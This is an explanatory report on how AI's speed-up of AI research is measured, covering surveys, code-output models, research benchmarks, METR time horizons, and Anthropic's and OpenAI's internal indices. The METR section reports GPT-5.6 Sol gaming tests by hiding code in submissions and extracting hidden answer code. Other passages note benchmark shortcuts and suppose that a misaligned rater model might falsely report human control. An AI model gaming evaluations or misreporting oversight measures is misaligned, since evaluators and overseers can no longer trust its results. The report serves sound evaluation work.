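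A company's choice of what to ask and publish can make survey results misleading even if every respondent answers accurately. Anthropic's surveys for its two previous models, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, had fewer than 20 participants each. Any difference between their results and those of the 130-person poll could reflect a change of sample rather than a change in productivity. If a laboratory polled several teams and published only the most impressive result, outsiders could not tell. Publishing the questions, the response rate and the full spread of answers after every release would make such selective reporting harder.

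### Working backwards from code

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has estimated uplift at Anthropic without relying on self-reports. METR published his analysis in July 2026, with a note that some of his colleagues disagree. He starts from Anthropic's report that each contributor merges eight times as much code as before, and estimates the uplift this implies.

The uplift formula with σ, given earlier, comes from his model, in which AI speeds up only coding. If people divide their time to get the most research done,

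M = s^σ / U^(σ−1)

where M is the growth in code output, U is the uplift, and s and σ are again the speed-up in coding and the elasticity of substitution. He assumes that researchers used to spend half of their time coding. With σ = 1, the uplift is then the square root of 8, or about 2.8.

Kwa's estimate changes little with σ, from 2.75 at σ = 0.5 to 3.07 at σ = 3. If code is a poor substitute for other work, people would write eight times as much only if coding had become extremely fast (23 times faster at σ = 0.5), and that would free a lot of time for everything else. If it is a good substitute, a smaller speed-up is enough (4.2 times at σ = 3), because people move most of their time into coding.

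The assumption about coding time affects the uplift estimate much more. At σ = 1, the uplift would be 1.9 if coding had taken 30 per cent of researchers' time, and 4.3 if it had taken 70 per cent. Kwa chose 50 per cent because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is very unsure about it. Anthropic could settle the figure with records of how its staff spent their time before coding agents.

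The extra lines may also be worth less than the old ones. Ten developers in METR's 2025 trial produced somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as much code on tasks where they could use AI. If Anthropic's code has grown longer by a factor of 1.83, the middle of that range, the eightfold increase falls to 4.4-fold. Kwa also considers that AI may speed up routine code more than important code. Together, the two adjustments reduce the uplift to between 1.8 and 2.1.

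Demirer and colleagues' GitHub study gives another reason to suspect that the new code is worth less. It estimated the elasticity between AI's output and the human effort that follows it at 0.25. This isn't quite the same quantity as Kwa's σ, but with σ = 0.25, coding would have to be about 270 times faster in his model to explain Anthropic's figures. Nobody has reported a speedup close to that. Either code replaces other work much more readily in AI research than in ordinary software, or many of Anthropic's extra lines add little.

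Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. He points out that AI probably helps with more than code. If it made everything else 1.3 times faster, his simplest estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. Together, the poll and the code suggest that Anthropic's researchers probably get at least twice as much done with AI, but the evidence is too weak to tell whether the uplift is twofold or fourfold.

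### Choosing between trials, surveys and logs

| Method | Cost | Likely bias | Time to a result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Randomised trial | High | Too low, if keen users stay away or withhold tasks | Months |
| Survey | Low | Too high, if people misjudge work without AI or count low-value tasks | Days to weeks |
| Time logs and screen recordings | High if people label them by hand | Unclear, especially when several agents run at once | Weeks to months |
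| Code output combined with a model | Low for a company with good records | Too high, if new code is longer or less useful | Days |

Surveys are cheap mainly when a company questions its own staff. METR paid about 70 per cent of its survey respondents an average of $200, a total of nearly $50,000. Its 2025 trial took roughly 490 hours of developers' time, or about $74,000 at $150 an hour. The trial also took the researchers much more work than the survey, because they labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by hand at a resolution of about ten seconds. A poll on a company's internal chat avoids nearly all of this expense and work, so a laboratory could repeat one with every new model.

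Trials are often too slow to track how much AI speeds up researchers. METR started its second round in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time its researchers believed that developers were getting more from AI than a year earlier. Time logs can show whether researchers have moved from writing code to checking it, but not how they would have spent their time without AI. Estimating that still requires an experiment or guesswork.

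Uplift will probably become harder to guess, because a researcher who has used coding agents throughout their career has no earlier way of working to compare with. Uplift also has no meaning for research that AI does without a person, because there is no researcher whose output could be compared. The measure is therefore most useful in the human-directed scenario, and could miss a move to the closed loop entirely.

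Outsiders can run trials on public software projects, but they need a laboratory's cooperation to study its researchers. METR recommends that AI companies ask about value rather than speed, and preferably survey managers or productivity specialists instead of the people using the tools. It also wants to survey the same people repeatedly to compare their forecasts with their later reports. The median respondent to its 2026 survey estimated that AI increased the value of their work by a factor of 1.3 in March 2025 and 2 in March 2026, and expected a factor of 2.5 by March 2027.

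METR also suggests asking people how much they would need to be paid to give up AI for a month, then taking it away from some of them at random. A laboratory could extend this into a trial by comparing the work of researchers who lost AI with that of colleagues who kept it. But if the fourfold estimate is right, each researcher without AI would lose three-quarters of a month's output, and that loss would grow as AI improves.

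## Which research tasks can AI agents complete on their own?

Uplift doesn't apply to work that an AI agent does alone, so evaluators give the agent a research task and check the result. Such tests are leading indicators of automation, and outsiders can run many of them. Their main weakness is that a task is easiest to score when someone has already decided what a good answer looks like, and deciding that is often the hard part of research.

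By late 2026, agents could do nearly all of the engineering in these tests, including some tasks that would take a person days. They did much worse when they had to choose a direction or recognise that their current one was failing.

### Benchmarks for research work

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) surveys the main research benchmarks. The table matches six of them to the research steps described earlier.

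| Benchmark | What the agent has to do | Step of research | Scoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CORE-Bench | Reproduce the results of published studies from their code and data | Running experiments | Automatic, against the known results |
| MLE-bench | Enter 75 contests from Kaggle, a site for data-science competitions | Writing code and running experiments | Automatic, against human leaderboards |
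| RE-Bench | Solve seven research-engineering problems in machine learning | Writing code and running experiments | Automatic, with human experts under time limits for comparison |
| PostTrainBench | Give small language models further training so that they answer questions better | Running experiments | Automatic, after a fixed time |
| MLS-Bench | Devise and build a better method for a known AI system | Choosing ideas, within narrow limits | Automatic, against human experts |
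| MLR-Bench | Turn topics from academic workshops into research papers | All four | AI reviewers with a marking scheme |

Most of these benchmarks test whether an agent can build and run things, not whether it can choose what to study.

CORE-Bench tests whether AI agents can reproduce the results of published studies. At its hardest level, the agent gets a study's code, data and README file (the notes that come with the software), but no instructions for running the code. It has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the results. The original test set has 45 studies from computer science, medicine and the social sciences, all of which the designers knew could be reproduced. AI systems succeeded about 20 per cent of the time in 2024. According to Anthropic, they saturated the benchmark fifteen months later, meaning that scores were too close to the maximum to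 measure further progress.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) then found that the high scores reflected real ability, even though the original benchmark had measured it badly. Using logs of the agents' work, the researchers found errors in 15 tasks, such as wrong reference answers, and shortcuts in 20. In some cases, an agent could read the answer from a file left over from an earlier run instead of running the code. Weaker agents had rarely got far enough to expose these faults. The researchers fixed or removed the faulty tasks and added new ones, for a total of 39. The best agent still solved all of them, and the next four missed only one each. Agents also did about as well on a separate set of 19 tasks, mostly from physics, engineering and economics.

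The scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work. GPT-5.4 solved 37 of the 39 tasks in one scaffold and only 20 in another. A low score may reflect the scaffold, so it is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability unless the evaluators have tried hard to bring that ability out.

Nadgir and colleagues also had agents rate their confidence in their answers. Five OpenAI models passed 93 per cent of the time but reported an average confidence of 32 per cent, and no model's ratings distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones better than chance. This does no harm on a benchmark, where the evaluator has the answers, but in real research someone has to decide which results to trust without an answer key.

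Agents can saturate a benchmark without making researchers enormously faster. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, people working with an agent reproduced results about twice as fast as people working alone. The true speedup was probably larger, because a fifth of the unaided attempts hit the three-hour limit.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

Scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, because 60 per cent on one may be more impressive than 90 per cent on another. METR puts tasks on a common scale by measuring how long each takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a given success rate, usually 50 or 80 per cent.

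METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR first pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks as fast as they can. It averages the times of those who succeed, using the geometric mean, and relies on expert estimates for some tasks without good timings. The model then attempts each task six times, for about 1,000 runs in all. METR fits a logistic curve to the results, which can be written as

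P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k)

where P is the chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the 50 per cent horizon and k is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, P is one half. If k were 1, each doubling of a task's length would halve the odds of success, and the 80 per cent horizon would be a quarter of the 50 per cent one. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of 3 hours.

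A 12-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. The people METR timed were new to each task, like freelancers or new hires, and someone who already knew the project might have needed far less time. A 12-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the agent can replace 12 hours of an experienced researcher's work. The agent's chance of success on individual tasks of that length can also be far from even. GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

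METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes and found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Horizons have since doubled faster, roughly every four months. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, reached about 12 hours.

This growth rate is more reliable than the horizon of any one model. In a LessWrong post, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with different treatments of the human timings. The doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but accounting for people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out of its averages, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 per cent. A systematic error in the timings as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide the horizons by 2.3.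 ErnestScribbler also could not rule out that METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, which would make long tasks look too short and growth in horizons look too slow.

A more basic objection is that METR's tasks are much tidier than real work. They are self-contained, with clear success criteria that a computer can check. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* points out that no model in METR's original results succeeded more than 30 per cent of the time on the messier half of the tasks. Those models are now well out of date, but the gap between tidy and messy work remains. METR has since found that agents' scores drop substantially when evaluators assess the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic checks.

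### Running out of hard tasks

Fitting the curve requires failures as well as successes, because if a model solves nearly every task in the test, there is little evidence of where its success rate would fall to 50 per cent. Opus 4.6 solved some of METR's hardest tasks, and its 12-hour estimate had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours, as Lee (2026) noted in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. With such a wide interval, it was hard to tell whether progress had sped up or the estimate was noisy. In May 2026 METR reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable with its existing tasks.

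The next problem was cheating. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses methods the task forbids. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depends almost entirely on how METR scores these attempts.

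| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

Counting cheating as failure understates the model's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Excluding the attempts removes all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper limit is more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied.

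METR responded by building a harder test, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published the results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR estimates that some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, according to figures from The Information cited by Faisal (2026) in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*.

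AI agents with a week-long time horizon on METR's tasks have a shorter one on a laboratory's daily work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates a success rate of only 46 per cent in October on the company's own research tasks of two to four hours.

### Anthropic's internal tests

Anthropic has published four measures of Claude's research ability. In the first, Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach a 4-fold speed-up. Anthropic cautions that the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves and should not be taken for a real-world gain in training speed.

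An experiment by METR shows how much AI agents' results depend on their starting point. It used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised entry to improve and let them spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, made training only about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*.

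METR used these results to estimate an "expenditure horizon", the budget below which AI produces more improvement than people for the same money and above which it produces less. The six models' horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. People had needed roughly $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent gain, though METR is very unsure of that figure. Frontier laboratories have presumably worked hard on their own training code already, so the speedrun is probably a better guide than the 52-fold result to what agents could add there. Even so, 1 per cent gains could add up if agents kept finding them cheaply.

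The second test comes closer to a complete research project. Anthropic gave a team of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Scores were expected to fall between what the weak model achieved by itself and what the strong model achieved after training on correct answers, and the goal was to close as much of that gap as possible. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of it in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined working time, using about $18,000 of computing power.

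The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment themselves, which is much more impressive than making existing code faster. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models, which matters because a laboratory wants methods that work on its real models. Agents that can check their score after every attempt can try many variations and keep whichever scores best, including some that work only in the test setting. The people in the comparison also had far fewer hours than the agents, though running many agents at once is a real advantage of automation.

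Anthropic's third test measures judgement. Its researchers took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a colleague and Claude were investigating an open-ended problem, such as why a training run kept crashing. They found 129 moments when the person had taken an unhelpful direction. They then showed various Claude models only the work up to each of these moments and had them propose a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's step or the person's was better. It preferred Opus 4.5's step in 51 per cent of comparisons and Mythos Preview's in 64 per cent.

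Every moment in the set was one where the researcher had made a poor choice, so the results don't show that Claude has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments where the person's next move was already strong, and there the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. If every decision resembled those in one of the two sets, researchers would have to choose poorly more than two-thirds of the time for a model with win rates of 64 and 20 per cent to beat them more often than not. The rise from 51 to 64 per cent is still evidence of improvement, since both models faced the same set of moments.

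The fourth measure is the success rate of everyday coding sessions. A Claude judge counts a session as successful if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 per cent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Such a large rise probably reflects better models, but the rate also depends on which tasks staff choose to hand over. It could rise because they have learned what Claude does well, or fall because they have started to give it harder work. The measure doesn't test whether Claude can decide what is worth doing, because a person had already decided that in every session.

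### Research questions without an answer key

Some developers have tested the whole research process by submitting AI-written papers to conferences. In 2025, developers submitted three papers written by a system called AI Scientist-v2 to a workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. This is weak evidence because peer review is inconsistent. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, twice had two committees review the same papers, and the results suggested that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the successes.

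Kirgis and colleagues tried a method they call shadow evaluation. They took two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but were not yet public, and gave the central question of each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how the personas that language models can adopt are structured and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables has changed in character. An author of each original paper then graded the agent's paper as a conference reviewer would.

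Using unpublished work avoids contamination, which happens when the answers to a test are in a model's training data or on the web. A contaminated test may measure memory instead of ability. The risk is greatest for benchmarks built from published papers or old contests, and grows as a benchmark ages.

Each agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for chips, and full web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faults on the machines and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable draft. Nine of the eleven collaborators who made predictions beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

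The reviewers nonetheless gave both papers clear rejections, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents' first ideas resembled the original authors' early ideas, but the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them after weak results. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried six ways to build a detector, gave up on all of them within 14 hours, and wrote a paper arguing that the approach could not work. Its reviewer called that conclusion a "huge leap" from a few failed attempts.

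The agents had AI reviewers check their drafts. In fifteen rounds, the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance, and it raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed better experiments or a fresh start. Both agents finished with more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

A rerun of the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, in OpenAI's own scaffold, had most of the same faults. This agent did find realistic data, but it used its whole budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for properly testing the most promising one.

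Two questions are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of their core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near. They also required each agent to produce a paper, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result instead of admitting failure. They could not test Anthropic's strongest model, Fable 5, because the company had limited its abilities in frontier AI research. But the papers had such basic faults that a more lenient reviewer would probably have rejected them too.

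These results are compatible with Anthropic's. In the supervision project, the agents had a number to improve and could tell after each attempt whether they were getting closer, whereas in the shadow evaluations they had to decide for themselves what evidence would answer the question and when to give up on an approach. The disagreement is about how much of AI progress depends on each kind of work. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental and comes from researchers scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents could speed up much of AI development without good research judgement. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of frontier development requires open-ended research, so their result can't rule this out.

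### Testing judgement

The newest evidence suggests that judgement was still a weakness in November 2026. In one task from METR's update, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful, as Newsroom America reports. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Other new benchmarks are also moving away from tidy engineering problems. *Into the Unknown* (2026) covers open scientific questions, and *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026) covers the whole research process.

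Such tests cost more than automatic ones because experts spend days grading each result, and the experts may disagree about why an agent failed. Kirgis and colleagues could not agree on whether their agents lacked creativity, had poor judgement or had become fixed on an early idea. But the tests can still give early warning, because they cover work that laboratories have not yet been able to hand over to agents. If the original authors in a shadow evaluation would accept the agent's paper, or if a Claude model regularly beat researchers at moments when the researchers had chosen well, that would be a much more important sign than another rise in a coding score.

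Agents could become better at research with little warning. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts, has worked best where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. If AI reviewers could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as scores to train models in research judgement. The reviewers in the shadow evaluations rejected both papers, but both were bad, so Kirgis and colleagues cannot tell whether the reviewers recognised poor work or would have rejected anything. Outsiders could test this by giving the same reviewers a mixture of strong and weak unpublished papers. The test would cost far less than another six-day run, and the reviewers might pass it well before agents' own research improved.

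## How much of a laboratory's research does AI lead?

A benchmark measures what an agent can do on tasks an evaluator sets, but a laboratory may give its own agents much more or much less work than that. A more direct approach is to list the tasks that make up AI research and rate how much of each one AI now does. Epoch AI published such a list and a rating scale in June 2026. By September, OpenAI had sorted its agents' work into Epoch AI's categories, and Anthropic had used the scale to estimate that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development.

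### Epoch AI's task list

Economists who study automation often use O\*NET, a database that describes about 1,000 American jobs and the tasks in each. Its nearest match for an AI researcher is "Computer and Information Research Scientists". The first task listed there is to analyse problems and develop solutions involving computer hardware and software, which could describe almost anything an AI engineer does. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) therefore proposes a more detailed list for AI research alone, with more than sixty tasks in six categories.

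The first category, Decide, covers what to work on and where to put resources. Design covers research ideas and engineering plans, and Build covers code and datasets. Run includes training models, maintaining the hardware and serving models to customers. Analyse covers experimental results and model behaviour, and Communicate covers reporting findings and decisions. Each category has subcategories, which contain the individual tasks. For example, one subcategory of Run is monitoring runs, which involves watching them in progress, catching problems and fixing them.

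Epoch AI compiled the list from earlier research and brainstorming, then rated how far it thought current AI automates each task. The table shows the scale. The examples in the last column are illustrative and do not come from Epoch AI.

| Level | Role of AI | How an engineer might look after a training run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AL0 | Adds nothing | Watches the charts and fixes faults alone |
| AL1 | Occasionally convenient | Asks a chatbot what an error message means |
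| AL2 | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | Has AI draft a script that flags odd readings, then checks the script and investigates each flag |
| AL3 | Does large parts under close direction | Tells an agent which settings to test, then chooses the fix |
| AL4 | Does most of the task from a high-level request, while a person supervises and approves | Asks an agent to keep the run healthy, then approves its repairs |
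| AL5 | Does the task with little or no human involvement | Sleeps while an agent finds and repairs the faults |

Epoch AI split a task in two whenever AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also divided tasks more finely where research "taste" matters, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree about how soon AI will have such taste. This makes the list useful for tracking automation, but the number of tasks doesn't measure the amount of work. Splitting one decision into three tasks would triple its weight in the count even though the work stayed the same.

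Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective and the list a first attempt. It also doubts that every task has to be automated before progress speeds up dramatically. For example, human researchers write memos to summarise their findings, but AI systems might share results in some other way. If future AI makes progress in ways that look nothing like human research, the list could miss it completely.

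### How Anthropic built its index

Anthropic went further by rating the work its own staff and agents do. In September 2026 it published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers AI's part in research, the oversight of agents and the division of computing power. Anthropic measures AI's part in research with the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, which Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes as a prototype.

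IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how Anthropic built the measure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its internal work records from July 2026, including Slack messages, and arranged the tasks in a tree of 542 nodes. The 378 narrowest nodes are the task categories, with an average of about 40 sampled tasks each. Claude investigated how staff carried out the work in these categories and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude model then read the findings and assigned an automation level.

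*Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* (Campbell, 2026) reports that the published series starts in August 2025. Anthropic drew its tasks from records dating from eleven months later, so the early readings are reconstructions of how people used to work.

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26 per cent of the work (AL4) in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the August work was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so at least 64 per cent was at AL3, where Claude did large parts of the task under close direction.

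These figures are shares of tasks, although some coverage treated them as evidence about speed. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, called the result the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. But Anthropic's research staff had estimated a fourfold uplift in March, only a month after the index put the share of work led by Claude at under 1 per cent. If both figures are roughly right, nearly all of that uplift came from work that people still directed closely. The share of work that AI leads could therefore have been a poor guide to uplift from the start.

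The absence of any work at AL5 also offers little reassurance if most of the danger comes before that level. In May, METR (2026) criticised the case in Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate research before fully automating it. Epoch AI likewise notes that an intelligence explosion could start well before full automation.

It also depends on how strictly Anthropic applies the definition. As Mint describes AL5, an AI system would have to identify a problem, decide what to do about it, and build, test and deploy a solution, all without human involvement. Epoch AI's looser wording allows "little or no human involvement" in a single task, so a laboratory that lets agents restart crashed jobs overnight already has some work at AL5.

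### Twenty-six per cent of what?

To turn hundreds of ratings into one percentage, a laboratory has to decide how much each task counts. Suppose it has 100 tasks and AI leads 26 of them, but those 26 take up 10 per cent of staff hours. The index is 26 per cent if every task counts equally and 10 per cent if tasks are weighted by staff hours.

The lower figure is more realistic if the 26 tasks were always small jobs, but they may take few hours because AI now does them. Suppose all 100 tasks used to take ten hours each, and AI has cut the staff time on its 26 to a little over three hours each. Those tasks now account for about 83 of 823 staff hours, or 10 per cent, down from 26 per cent before AI. An index weighted by current hours would understate automation more and more as AI got better, and a task that needed no staff time would have no weight in it.

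Weighting tasks by the hours each took before AI avoids this problem and gives something close to p in the bottleneck formula. In the example, the whole set of tasks now takes 823 hours instead of 1,000, a speed-up of only 1.2, with an upper limit of 1.35. But the weights would become harder to estimate every year, since people forget how long tasks used to take, and tasks that didn't exist before AI have no earlier hours to use.

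Neither method measures how important a task is. A research director may take an afternoon to decide which model to train next, while an engineer spends a month moving data between storage systems. The director's decision could affect the pace of progress more, but an index weighted by time would give it very little weight.

Separate figures for each of Epoch AI's six categories would help more than a better overall weighting. In the human-directed scenario, AI could lead most of Build, Run and Analyse while people still led Decide. A closed loop requires AI to take over Decide as well. Both changes raise the overall index, so a rise in it does not show whether people still choose the direction of research.

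### The line between collaborating and leading

The index is particularly sensitive to the boundary between AL3 and AL4, because so much of the work is at AL3. That boundary is also unclear, since an engineer who gives an agent a broad request and then corrects it five times could reasonably choose either level.

A slightly more generous rater who moved a quarter of the AL3 work up a level would raise the index from 26 to 42 per cent, while a slightly stricter one who moved a quarter of the AL4 work down a level would lower it to about 20 per cent. Claude's work would be the same in both cases. The figure for AL3 and above wouldn't change either, but it has little room left to rise.

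A threshold like this can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose each task has an underlying degree of automation, these degrees follow a bell curve across all tasks, and the whole curve moves upwards at a constant speed. The table shows the share of tasks above the AL4 line if that share was 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

| Month | Share of tasks at AL4 or above |
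| --- | --- |
| February 2026 | 1% |
| May 2026 | 7% |
| August 2026 | 26% |
| November 2026 | 58% |
| February 2027 | 85% |

This is an illustration, not a forecast, because the remaining tasks may be much harder for AI to lead. But it shows that the share could have risen from under 1 to 26 per cent, and could reach 58 per cent in November, without automation speeding up. The monthly share at every level from AL0 to AL5 would be more useful, because it would show outsiders whether a large block of work had moved just past the line or many tasks had advanced a long way.

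### Claude as the rater

Using Claude makes the index cheap enough to repeat often. METR criticised the survey in Anthropic's February risk report partly for its small sample and coarse questions. The index improves on both, covering thousands of tasks in hundreds of categories. But it replaces staff opinions with Claude's judgement of what staff wrote down.

The rating model is separate from the one that investigates, which should stop the investigator from simply defending its first impression. The two may still make similar mistakes, since both are versions of Claude. For instance, if an agent writes a confident summary of a finished experiment, both may conclude that it led the work, even though a researcher had rejected three earlier versions in conversation. They may also underrate AI's role if staff post an agent's result under their own names, just as developers submit AI's code with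 no record that AI wrote it. It is hard to say which error is more common without checking some of the ratings against what the people who did the work remember.

The index could also move when Anthropic changes the rater, even if the work stays the same. A newer Claude may be better at finding AI's contributions in the records, or may judge differently what counts as leading. Anthropic could deal with this by having each new rater re-score a sample of old records and publishing how the scores differ.

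For now, the main risk of using Claude as the rater is ordinary error. But in the closed-loop scenario, the rater would belong to the same family of models whose influence people wanted to limit, and a misaligned model might have reason to report that people were still in charge. An index meant to warn of that scenario shouldn't depend only on Claude.

### Tasks that appear and disappear

Work records contain only what people write down, and people write less about work that runs smoothly without them. At OpenAI, for example, researchers used to ask other teams for help with faulty experiments in an internal channel and at regular office hours. The channel now gets fewer posts because coding agents have taken over the troubleshooting. Several teams have noticed fewer people at their office hours in 2026, and one team has stopped holding them. A sample of the company's chat messages would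 now contain fewer requests for help, even though agents may be solving more faults than ever.

An index of the share of tasks that AI leads could fall as automation increases, if people stop mentioning tasks that have become routine. Suppose that AI leads 26 of 100 tasks, then becomes fully autonomous at ten of the 26, which become so routine that nobody mentions them any more. A new sample would find 90 tasks, of which AI leads 16, and the index would fall from 26 to 18 per cent. Fully autonomous work (AL5) is the most likely to leave no human messages, so a method that relies heavily on such messages could miss the first cases.

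New tasks, such as Claude's 800 small fixes at Anthropic, have the opposite effect. If the original 100 tasks grow to 120 and AI leads all 20 new ones, the index rises from 26 to 38 per cent, although people still do everything they did before.

Both effects complicate the comparison with February. A task list from July includes work that had barely begun in February and leaves out work that people had abandoned by then. Statisticians have the same difficulty with consumer prices, because shoppers stop buying some goods and start buying others. A laboratory could borrow their solution and publish two versions of the index, one with a fixed list of tasks and one with an updated list. A wide gap between the two versions would show that the mix of work was changing quickly.

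The index depends on what a company allows its AI agents to do as well as on what they are able to do. Anthropic expects its measurements to shift if companies agree to slow frontier development. A fall in the index after such an agreement might mean only that the company had restricted its agents.

### What a replication would need

According to Campbell, Anthropic believes that other laboratories could reproduce the index with their own data and have third parties validate it. Those third parties would need the task list, the weights, the instructions given to both Claude models and a sample of the original records. They would also need to talk to staff, because it isn't possible to determine who directed a piece of work from the records alone.

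The most valuable check would be for an evaluator to pick just 200 tasks at random and have two people rate each one. The raters would first interview whoever did the work, and they would not see Claude's rating. If the true share at AL4 were 26 per cent, the sample's result would usually fall within six percentage points of that, which is precise enough to expose a serious bias in Claude's ratings. Disagreements between the two raters would show how unclear the line between AL3 and AL4 is.

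Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk assessors, and expects them to monitor figures such as the index. Outsiders may still be unable to check the evaluators' reasoning. For a separate project, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided sensitive data but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also summarised METR as concluding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. This fits the zero at AL5 but is a narrower finding, since many of a laboratory's tasks are much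 less important than those contributions.

### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI uses a milestone and several separate measurements instead of one index. On 6 September 2026 it announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

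Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) objects that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and judged the result. The definition is also easy to meet, because it doesn't say how often the system must succeed. On Epoch AI's scale, carrying out a task that takes several days sounds like AL4, but "under human direction" could equally mean AL3.

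OpenAI's data on interventions are more informative. Between roughly February and July 2026, people stepped in at least once during more than half of agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If agents succeeded at half of all tasks of that length, for example, they would have completed fewer than a quarter without help. These tasks are shorter than the few-day tasks in the definition, and OpenAI found that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex.

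Counting interventions could make the boundary between AL3 and AL4 much less subjective. For example, a laboratory could count a task as AI-led only if the person approved the result and redirected the agent no more than once in a day's work. The limit would be arbitrary, but all laboratories could apply the same one. An intervention doesn't always mean that the agent was failing, since researchers also change their minds about what they want.

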